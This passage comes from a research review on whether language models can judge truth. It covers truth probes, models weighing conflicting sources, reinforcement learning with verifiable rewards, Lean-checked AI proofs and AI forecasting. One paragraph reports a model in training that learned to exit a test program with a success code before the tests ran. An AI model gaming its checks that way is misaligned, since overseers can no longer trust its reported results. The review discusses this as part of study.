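To test whether the probes created the pattern themselves, Bao and colleagues randomized the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter model. AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the pattern comes from training. Probes fitted on simple statements also worked to some degree on exam and trivia questions. On trivia questions, 55.3% of the trained model's attempts were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of those attempts, and 64.1% of the accepted ones were correct. The probe therefore kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones.

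*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) suggests that probes struggle with negation partly because of which layer researchers choose. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to zero, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. It was probably detecting the association between Paris and France, regardless of the word "not". The problem had gone by the middle layers. Bao and colleagues had probed this model at about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the change was still under way, so a later layer might have improved its result of four out of six. Model size may still matter, since nobody has shown that a later layer would help the smallest Llama 2 model.

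Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check. Probes remained nearly perfect on pairs of facts joined by "and", and on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check without counting. With three or more cities, AUROC dropped to about 0.8 even for probes trained on that task, and a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists. Results for arithmetic were similar. A probe could classify 37 + 15 = 52 as correct, but probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. All four models in the study, with between 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, had trouble with the harder counting tasks.

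The results on the harder tasks may reflect what the models could work out more than how they represent truth. The wrong answers in the arithmetic test were within ten of the right one, and a small model that reads a three-step sum once may never have computed the result. A probe would then have no judgment of truth to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, nor did they test reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports a compatible result in small models, where a single direction captured less of the available information about truth as the share of facts that the model could not produce grew.

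Instructions also affect which direction best separates true statements from false ones. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the best direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one without instructions. A random phrase in place of the question changed the direction less. So it is a little misleading to speak of "the" truth direction of a model. But with the instructions in place, a probe trained only on one-step sums classified the city facts almost perfectly, which suggests that the model doesn't keep arithmetic and geography entirely separate.

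### What a working probe would prove

If a probe passes all these tests, the model's activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones across several subjects. If changing the activations changes the model's verdict, the model also uses that information. This is evidence that the model handles true and false text differently. It does not show that the model can judge truth independently, because the information may have come entirely from what people have published. Probes work best on recalled facts, such as where Paris is, and a model could get those right just by absorbing what nearly every page says.

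A probe's success can be interpreted in at least three ways. The signal it detects could track what is true, even if most of the corpus says otherwise, what the corpus treats as true, or what a reliable writer would assert. Marks and Tegmark accept that their data cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed", because they chose statements that everyone agrees on. Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between accepted belief and fact.

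*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), gives some support to the corpus reading. They trained a very small model on text that grouped true statements with other true statements and false statements with other false ones, so knowing that one statement was false helped to predict the next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later developed a direction that separated true from false. If that direction depends on the memorised facts, the model would presumably also mark as true a falsehood stated consistently in the corpus.

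The speaker reading resembles the "truthful persona" of Joshi and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and a probe meant to find knowledge could find any of these sets of beliefs instead. In one of their tests, the unsupervised probes did better on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions when the prompt described a careful professor who avoided common myths. They also did better when the prompt gave only the instructions, without the professor, so the improvement doesn't seem to require a character.

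*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction separating what people in past eras believed from what they rejected was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The truth signal is therefore more than a mark of anything that somebody once believed, though it could still be a mark of what people believe now. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to the open model Qwen2.5-7B at the first turn of a conversation and left it unchanged. After the user's next message, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept. The facts and the training data do not change during a conversation, so the probe was at least partly detecting the model's current commitment to an answer.

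### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

A probe cannot distinguish two properties that always coincide in its training examples. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted only on cases where a model complied with instructions could not distinguish the truth from the answer the model had been instructed to give. More tests on facts like the location of Paris will not separate the three readings, because all three coincide there.

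One could instead train a model from scratch on an invented corpus about towns and their bridges. Every page agrees on some background facts, for example that a town's ferry closed in 1918 and that its bridge opened three years later. The pages disagree about the date itself, and a recognisable group of sources is right about almost everything else. The researcher fits a probe on undisputed claims and applies it to "The bridge opened in 1921", which is true. The readings predict different verdicts:

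| What the pages give as the date | Truth reading | Corpus reading | Speaker reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most are wrong, reliable sources are right | True | False | True |
| Most are right, reliable sources are wrong | True | True | False |
| Both are wrong, but the background facts imply 1921 | True | False | False |

The last row matters most for whether a model can judge truth independently, because the model could get it right only by reasoning against what its sources assert. A "false" verdict would be hard to interpret if the model had not added the three years to 1918 while reading, and the results on counting and multi-step sums suggest that small models often don't do this. A researcher would therefore first have to check that the model can work out the date. In the table, the corpus reading means what most pages assert, because a corpus that implies 1921 could also be said to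 treat 1921 as true in some sense. A reliable speaker means an actual writer, who can make mistakes.

A less demanding version would fit the probe first, train the model further on false claims, and then test whether the probe classifies those claims as true. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that such training did not degrade a probe fitted beforehand to Qwen3-32B, so the comparison seems feasible. Krestnikov's small models, which learned mathematics from a mixture of correct solutions and a consistent false rule, would also be suitable. He measured only the probabilities they gave to each answer. A probe could show whether a model that favoured the false rule in its output still marked the correct answer as true internally.

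## How models weigh sources that disagree

A chatbot that searches the web often retrieves pages that cannot all be right. For example, a search might return the blog that dates the bridge to 1911 and a page from the county archive that dates it to 1921. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, a term they also use when a page contradicts what a model learned in training. If the model has no other information about the bridge, it can only go by cues such as who makes each claim, how often the claim appears and how authoritative it sounds. Using these cues well would make a model harder to mislead, though the model would still not be judging truth independently.

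An early test, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models paragraphs on both sides of contested yes-or-no questions and told them to use only that text. A paragraph's relevance to the question affected the models' answers more than signs of reliability such as scientific references. People could read one paragraph on its own and say how convincing it was, but the models could not, even though some paragraphs swayed their answers more than others.

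### Who makes the claim, and how often

That test varied the content and style of the text, but not its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) isolated the effect of the source by using claims that a model had no other reason to prefer. They changed one detail at a time, such as a budget or a date of birth, in descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities. This gave 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory descriptions. Each pair appeared as two plain tables, to remove differences in writing style, and the model had to choose answer A or B.

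A model might still favour one answer for some unrelated reason, so the researchers measured its choice with and without invented sources above the tables. They defined source preference as:

P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives A a probability of 55% without sources and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a newspaper, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Every pair was also shown in both orders.

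All 13 open models in the study preferred a claim with any kind of source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. A speaker's age, gender or academic title had little effect, though most of the models slightly favoured women. People found men and holders of academic titles more credible in studies cited by Schuster and colleagues, who did not test people themselves.

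Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set one government agency against social media, and supported the social media claim in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift in preference | Which side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |
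| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

Showing the models one user's table twice adds no evidence, yet it had nearly the same effect as adding a second user with a separate copy. Naming two users above a single table had much less effect. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly to the number of people behind it. People have a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect: a statement seems more accurate to them if they have encountered it before.

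Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They penalised it for departing from the answers it had originally given without repetition, both when nothing was repeated and, with four times the weight, when a table appeared twice. Retraining and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repeating an unsourced claim against a government one from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model also kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

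In these experiments the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tables gave no way to tell which claim was true, so declining to answer would have been reasonable. When the researchers added that option and gave no source information, the average probability of declining ranged from 0.2% in two of the OLMo 2 models to 59.4% in one Qwen2.5 model.

Models can also rank sources in the opposite order from people. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) reused a study in which people from 24 countries rated deliberately meaningless statements from either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People rated the scientist 0.64 points more credible on a seven-point scale. Most models rated the spiritual leader higher, and the rest rated the two about equally. Neither ranking is an error, since the statements meant nothing. When the researchers reworded the statements in physics vocabulary,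 the spiritual leader lost credibility with the models, which suggests that they were rating how well the speaker fitted the subject.

### Recognising the better source without using it

A source's past accuracy is a better reason to rely on it than its name. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models scenarios in which two observers disagreed. One observer had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four. In separate requests, the researchers asked which observer had the better record and which report to support. They then swapped only the records and measured how far the choices moved. This swap effect is 0 points for a model that ignores the records and 100 for one that always follows the better record.

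Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, because the scenario leaves out what happened. Still, the observer with the better record is the better bet, even with only eight past reports from each. If only the two reported outcomes are possible and the observers make mistakes independently, the chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 7/8 × 4/8 = 28/64. The chance of the reverse is 1/8 × 4/8 = 4/64, so the odds are seven to one in favor of the first observer. The small sample makes the true odds less certain.

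| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could almost always identify the better record, but how much they used it ranged from not at all to completely. GPT-5.4 responded strongly, by 70.2 points, to whether reports came from separate original records or a shared one, so we can't conclude that it weighs evidence badly in general.

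Some of the results on repetition were more reassuring than those of Schuster and colleagues. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same record moved them by 5.7 points, compared with 58.7 when the second speaker had a separate record. These results may differ from Schuster and colleagues' because the scenarios stated where each report came from, which web pages such as the hotel's rarely do, but the models were also newer and the format was different. Changing the order of the reports, an irrelevant detail, still moved the same Qwen model's choices by 43.7 points.

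How much a model uses a source's record can depend on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising those facts by source made little further difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4 points. The 9-billion-parameter version stayed below one point throughout, so these prompt changes don't work on every model.

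In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between recognising a better source and relying on it. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of publications ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, and told the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. When an encyclopaedia article and a fan fiction story gave different figures, GPT-4o failed to give the encyclopaedia's figure 24.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the reasoning model o3.

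The models did much worse when the story was the only document with an answer. GPT-4o and o3 each repeated its figure in 99.8% of cases, although they were instructed to abstain if they weren't confident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on this task, repeated it in 71.3% of cases. The bridge case is similar, since one blog may be the only page that gives a date. These models are from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better.

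### Statistics that only look rigorous

A claim can also seem reliable because of how its author presents it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with workplace message threads in which four sources estimated a quantity such as customer retention, return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. They varied how one source, an analyst, presented a figure: alone, with a description of a sound method, with that method and valid statistics, with that method and impossible statistics, or with technical jargon that didn't fit the task. The model then had to give a single estimate.

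The impossible statistics contradicted the study the analyst described. In one retention example, the analyst reported 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow.

To measure the analyst's influence, the researchers used the Source Preference Index:

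SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, c is the average of the other sources (the consensus), and a is the analyst's figure (the focal value). If the consensus is 100, the analyst says 200 and the model estimates 160, the index is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6. An index of 0 means the model followed the consensus, and 1 means it followed the analyst. The formula also works when the analyst's figure is below the consensus. In one thread, the consensus was about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between roughly 0.8 and 0.9.

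Pradhan and Goley ran more than a million trials on six models from four families: Claude, Qwen, OLMo and OpenAI's GPT. The table gives the index when all the other sources disagreed with the analyst. The last two columns show the effect of a checklist that told the model which statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
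|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Yet when the models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they identified the narrow retention interval at least 95% of the time. The ill-fitting jargon also sounded technical, but it had hardly more influence than a bare number.

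The results behind the combined figures differed by topic. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence that all four sources had on the estimate. In the retention threads, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about the same share with impossible statistics as with a sound method and no statistics, so they gave the impossible numbers almost no credit. In the advertising threads, most models could not find the flaw even when they reviewed the claim on its own. The public health threads are the clearest case of a model failing to use an ability it had. Opus 4.5 identified that flaw 96% of the time when it reviewed the claim on its own, but it gave the analyst 84% of the influence with impossible statistics and 75% with valid ones.

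The checklist widened the gap between how much models relied on valid statistics and how much they relied on impossible ones. It did so in all six models, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces only "blanket skepticism" seems too harsh. But the checklist also made several models rely less on valid statistics, and a user rarely knows in advance which error to name. A more realistic instruction to verify that the numbers were consistent clearly widened the gap only in Opus 4.5.

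They also used probes to look for signs of the flaw in the internal activations of Qwen and OLMo. When the models were given only the analyst's message, probes trained on one topic could usually separate valid from impossible statistics on another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. With the full thread, these fell to 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. Either the models had not computed whether the numbers were possible before they began to reason, or that information was in a form the probes couldn't detect.

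### Confidence and open disagreement

A source can also affect how confident a model is in its answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) compares models with the rules of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a belief as a probability. Evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and counts against it if P(H | E) is smaller. Irrelevant evidence should leave the probability unchanged.

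On 200 science questions, a correct passage raised GPT-4o's stated confidence from 92.5% to 98.6% and its accuracy from 73% to 91.5%. A passage that belonged to a different question lowered confidence to 86.1% and accuracy to 70%, although it should have changed neither. When a correct passage came with added sentences that contradicted half of it, GPT-4o was still 97.7% confident and 90.5% accurate. This is consistent with Bayesian updating if the model already had enough information to reject the added sentences.

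Kim and colleagues also attributed evidence for the correct answer either to a reputable authority or to a less credible source, such as an anonymous poster. Stated confidence was higher for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when the source was reputable, but accuracy was higher when it was less credible. This result depended partly on how they measured confidence. When they estimated it by sampling several answers instead, stronger evidence usually went with higher accuracy. They had no human baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better.

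When sources disagree, the most useful answer is often to say so. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail to do this. The method splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to check each one against every document. One score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second score reflects how one-sided the evidence is. For each claim, it takes the documents that either support or contradict it and calculates the share that contradict it, then averages these shares across claims. A claim with three documents for it and one against contributes 0.25. Lower scores are better.

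Liu and colleagues asked for 100 short reports on contested topics and supplied documents that disagreed. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts reduced this only to 50.2%. They acknowledge that the scoring may explain part of this result. If a report says "1911 according to the blog and 1921 according to the archive," it discloses the disagreement, but the method could split the sentence into two disputed claims and count both against the report.

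Reporting a conflict doesn't settle which source to rely on. Liu and colleagues fed detected conflicts back to models answering TruthfulQA questions and asked them to try again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to consider the evidence carefully. Three other models gained about one point over the same comparison. These gains are small, and Namjoo and colleagues showed that this version of the test has problems. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then switched to a wrong answer after the feedback because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. The method gives every document equal weight. When the researchers had one model rate the documents' trustworthiness first, its accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

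### How training could teach trust in reliable sources

Models learn which sources to prefer during training, but ordinary pretraining makes this difficult. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that documents usually have no label showing their source, so a model has to identify sources largely by style. Telling sources apart could still improve its predictions, because a Wikipedia article probably helps to predict other text more than an anonymous forum post does.

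Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model would learn to favour the more reliable of two sources without direct instruction. They replaced the names of famous people with nonsense aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about them, such as "What did xyz do?", with the answer "Queen". The training data also included definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two random tags that stood for the sources. Definitions with the first tag always fitted the answers and those with the second never did, so only learning from the first source helped the model predict the answers.

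The next stage trained the model only on new definitions, without questions, and nothing in it rewarded treating the two tags differently. Yet when the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model's answers matched the reliable source's definitions more often than the unreliable source's. The first stage had led the model to learn more from later text with the reliable source's tag, an effect the researchers call implicit meta-learning.

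One possible explanation is that, during the first stage, training on a reliable definition and training on questions about the same alias come to change the model's parameters in similar directions. Learning a new definition from that source would then also improve the model's answers to questions it hasn't seen. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that these updates were better aligned for the reliable source, but they could not establish why.

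The effect was small, and the researchers demonstrated it only on artificial data. It grew with model size but faded as they averaged each update over more examples, and it almost disappeared when they used the whole dataset for every update. In one test, the model learned more from a completely new tag than from the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Learning which sources are reliable can also lead a model to absorb false claims. When the tags were right only half the time, they made no difference. But when they were right 95% of the time, the model learned more from the reliable source's occasional false definitions than from the unreliable source's occasional true ones. A publisher who was nearly always accurate might therefore be able to teach a model a few false claims.

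Developers could make sources easier to recognise by labelling them during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the rest. This improved benchmark results in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer their behaviour. But the aim was to learn more from the same data, and the improved results don't show that a model will discount an unreliable site.

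Labels may also weaken a model's ability to infer the kind of text from only a few words. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this effect using artificial languages, and as a result labels helped with long prompts but not with short ones. An address also identifies only the publisher, so the label on the hotel's page would name the hotel, not the blog that supplied the wrong date.

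## Checks on truth that do not come from published text

Source labels and track records can help a model choose between assertions, but the choice still depends on what people have published. The strong claim that a language model can do no more than this would be false if a model produced correct answers that were not in any text it had learned from, and something other than text confirmed them. Mathematics, forecasting and laboratory science are good places to look for such cases.

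### Rewards from a checking program

Developers can build a check of this kind into training. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the makers of Olmo 3 used it in their last training stage. Suppose the problem is to add up every multiple of 3 between 1 and 100. Training on it works roughly like this:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
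2. A program compares the final number in each attempt with the correct total, 1,683. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts were right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely.

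In symbols, the adjustment follows the direction

(1/G) Σ (r_i − r̄) ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Here x is the problem, y_i is one of the G attempts, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. π(y_i | x) is the probability the model gives that attempt, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Developers use more elaborate versions of the same principle. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

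This calculation does not use web pages. If a thousand pages gave the total as 1,680, pretraining would push the model towards 1,680, but every attempt ending in that number would still earn nothing. The consistent false rule that won in Krestnikov's prediction experiments would receive no reward on any problem. Published text still affects which answers the model tries at first. If false pages made the right answer so unlikely that it never came up in eight attempts, there would be no correct attempt to reinforce.

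The program also checks only what its author wrote it to check. If a developer copies the answer key from a website, the key will contain the website's mistakes. A model can also earn the reward without doing the task. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model in training learned to exit a program with a success code before all the tests had run. An attempt that reaches 1,683 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

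Better scores after such training don't prove that the checks taught the model anything. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reports that correct rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 29 points, while random rewards raised it by about 21. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so most of the gain from correct rewards probably came from abilities the model already had. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Answers to questions that nobody had answered before are a better test of whether a model can be right without being told.

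### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

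Many of the results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file states a theorem and proves it in steps that a small program checks against fixed rules of logic. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects the file, however many experts believe the theorem. An author can get around the check by marking a gap with the keyword "sorry" or adding an unproved assumption as an axiom, but anyone can search a file for both. It is harder to spot a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that this mistake produces no error message, only "a theorem that is true and off target".

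Lean proofs covered about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest were in ordinary mathematical prose, which OpenAI warned could contain errors. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the problems, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit.

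A sign error like this could not survive in a Lean version of the same argument. But a Lean proof may not follow the argument in the manuscript, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a faulty proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. The model wrote a valid Lean proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had therefore confirmed the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

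Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. In one estimate, the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This worst-case result does not prevent a mathematician from reading one formal statement and deciding whether it is the intended one.

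For the results without Lean proofs, readers have to rely on experts. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, Infobae reports, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in number theory, considered only seven relevant and found only one with a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In an earlier trial called First Proof, experts soon questioned several AI solutions that had looked credible, Scientific American reported.

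Asking another model doesn't settle whether a result is correct. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results. The model's reply described the result as "a serious hallucination", which could be correct or itself a mistake.

Outsiders depend even more on trust when they can't see a proof. In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

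The formally checked results are strong evidence against the strong claim. If nobody had published an answer to an open problem, a model could not have copied one, and whether Lean accepts a proof doesn't depend on who asserts the theorem. The model supplies candidate proofs and Lean judges them, so the independent check belongs to the two together. But random Lean code would almost never pass, so the model must be good at finding steps that follow. It is less clear how well the model can tell a good proof from a bad one without Lean. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help people judge this.

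Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If they are right, the model deserves less credit for originality, but the theorem is still proved.

### Questions about the future

Forecasting covers elections, wars and prices, where formal proof is impossible. If a question asks what will happen by September, a model that answers in June can't have read the answer. Researchers can then score the forecast when the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the event's real chance is q, the expected score is

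q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse, whereas the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticised reward a confident guess.

AI systems have quickly improved at forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

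One tournament is limited evidence, partly because luck matters and the human entrants were competing for a share of only $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. But it also reports a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. This separate finding makes luck a less convincing explanation for the tournament result.

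AI forecasting systems still get their information from published text. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It had read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five it gave a probability of 7%. A false report planted on those sites might have changed the figure. Unlike in the bridge example, a forecaster misled in this way will tend to lose points later, and its developer can find out why. Hindustan Times reports that Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which of them its system should use. Developers can also rerun a system on old questions, giving it only information from before the outcome, to see whether different instructions would have helped.

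The check usually still relies on a published source, because organisers learn the outcome from an official statistic or a news report. However, the forecaster couldn't have copied that source, and a good question names it in advance.

Some of the most useful forecasting questions may never be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how an election victory for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the party loses, nobody can observe the answer. If it wins and the market crashes, that doesn't show the victory was the cause. The post reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this one, and that experts thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

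### Results from a laboratory

An experiment can test a claim about nature directly, but it is often hard to tell how much of the answer a model already had. In February 2025 Google described its AI co-scientist, a set of language-model programs that propose and criticise hypotheses. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question they had already answered in unpublished work, which was how certain pieces of bacterial DNA that spread inside virus shells reach so many species of bacteria. Their experiments had shown that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter. After two days the AI system ranked this explanation first among its hypotheses.

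The magazine New Scientist then pointed out that the system had been working with a 2023 paper in which the same team reported that these pieces of DNA steal virus tails to spread. The missing step was that the tails could come from viruses of different species. Penadés accepted that the parts of the answer were already in print and credited the system with putting them together.

The experiments are good evidence that the hypothesis was right, since they didn't depend on the AI's answer. A single problem can't show how often the system is right, and the system wasn't the discoverer, since the team had reached the hypothesis first. Still, it did more than repeat its sources, because it drew a correct conclusion that none of them states. This resembles rejecting a date of 1911 for the bridge because its engineer was born in 1905, except that here a laboratory had checked the conclusion.

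### Where only testimony is available

None of these checks can settle when the bridge opened or whether a particular official took a bribe. Most questions about history and news can't be settled this way either. For these we rely on what other people say or write, which philosophers call testimony.

Most medical facts also reach a model this way. A clinical trial tests a drug on real patients, but the model has only the published report. It can detect percentages that don't add up or an impossibly narrow confidence interval, as Pradhan and Goley's models sometimes did. A fabricated report with consistent numbers would pass that check. Rerunning the trial would expose it, but that takes patients, money and years.

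An obvious reply is that people are in the same position. Hardly anyone has measured the distance to the sun or seen their own birth, and we don't usually say that people therefore can't judge truth. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that testimony deserves belief because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. On this view, trusting a witness is like trusting a thermometer that has been right before.

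The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done enough checking for Hume's argument to work. A person may have confirmed a few hundred reports, out of the many thousands they believe. If Hume means the experience of all humanity, a person knows about that only from other people's reports, so the argument is circular. This objection makes the gap between people and models look smaller, since both accept far more than they could ever confirm.

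Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. In his account, children start by believing almost everything and learn from experience when to be careful. Pretraining is a little like this early stage, because a model learns by default from whatever text it is given. But Reid's account makes trust reasonable only where speakers mostly try to tell the truth. Readers have much less reason to trust a page generated to attract clicks by someone who didn't care whether it was accurate.

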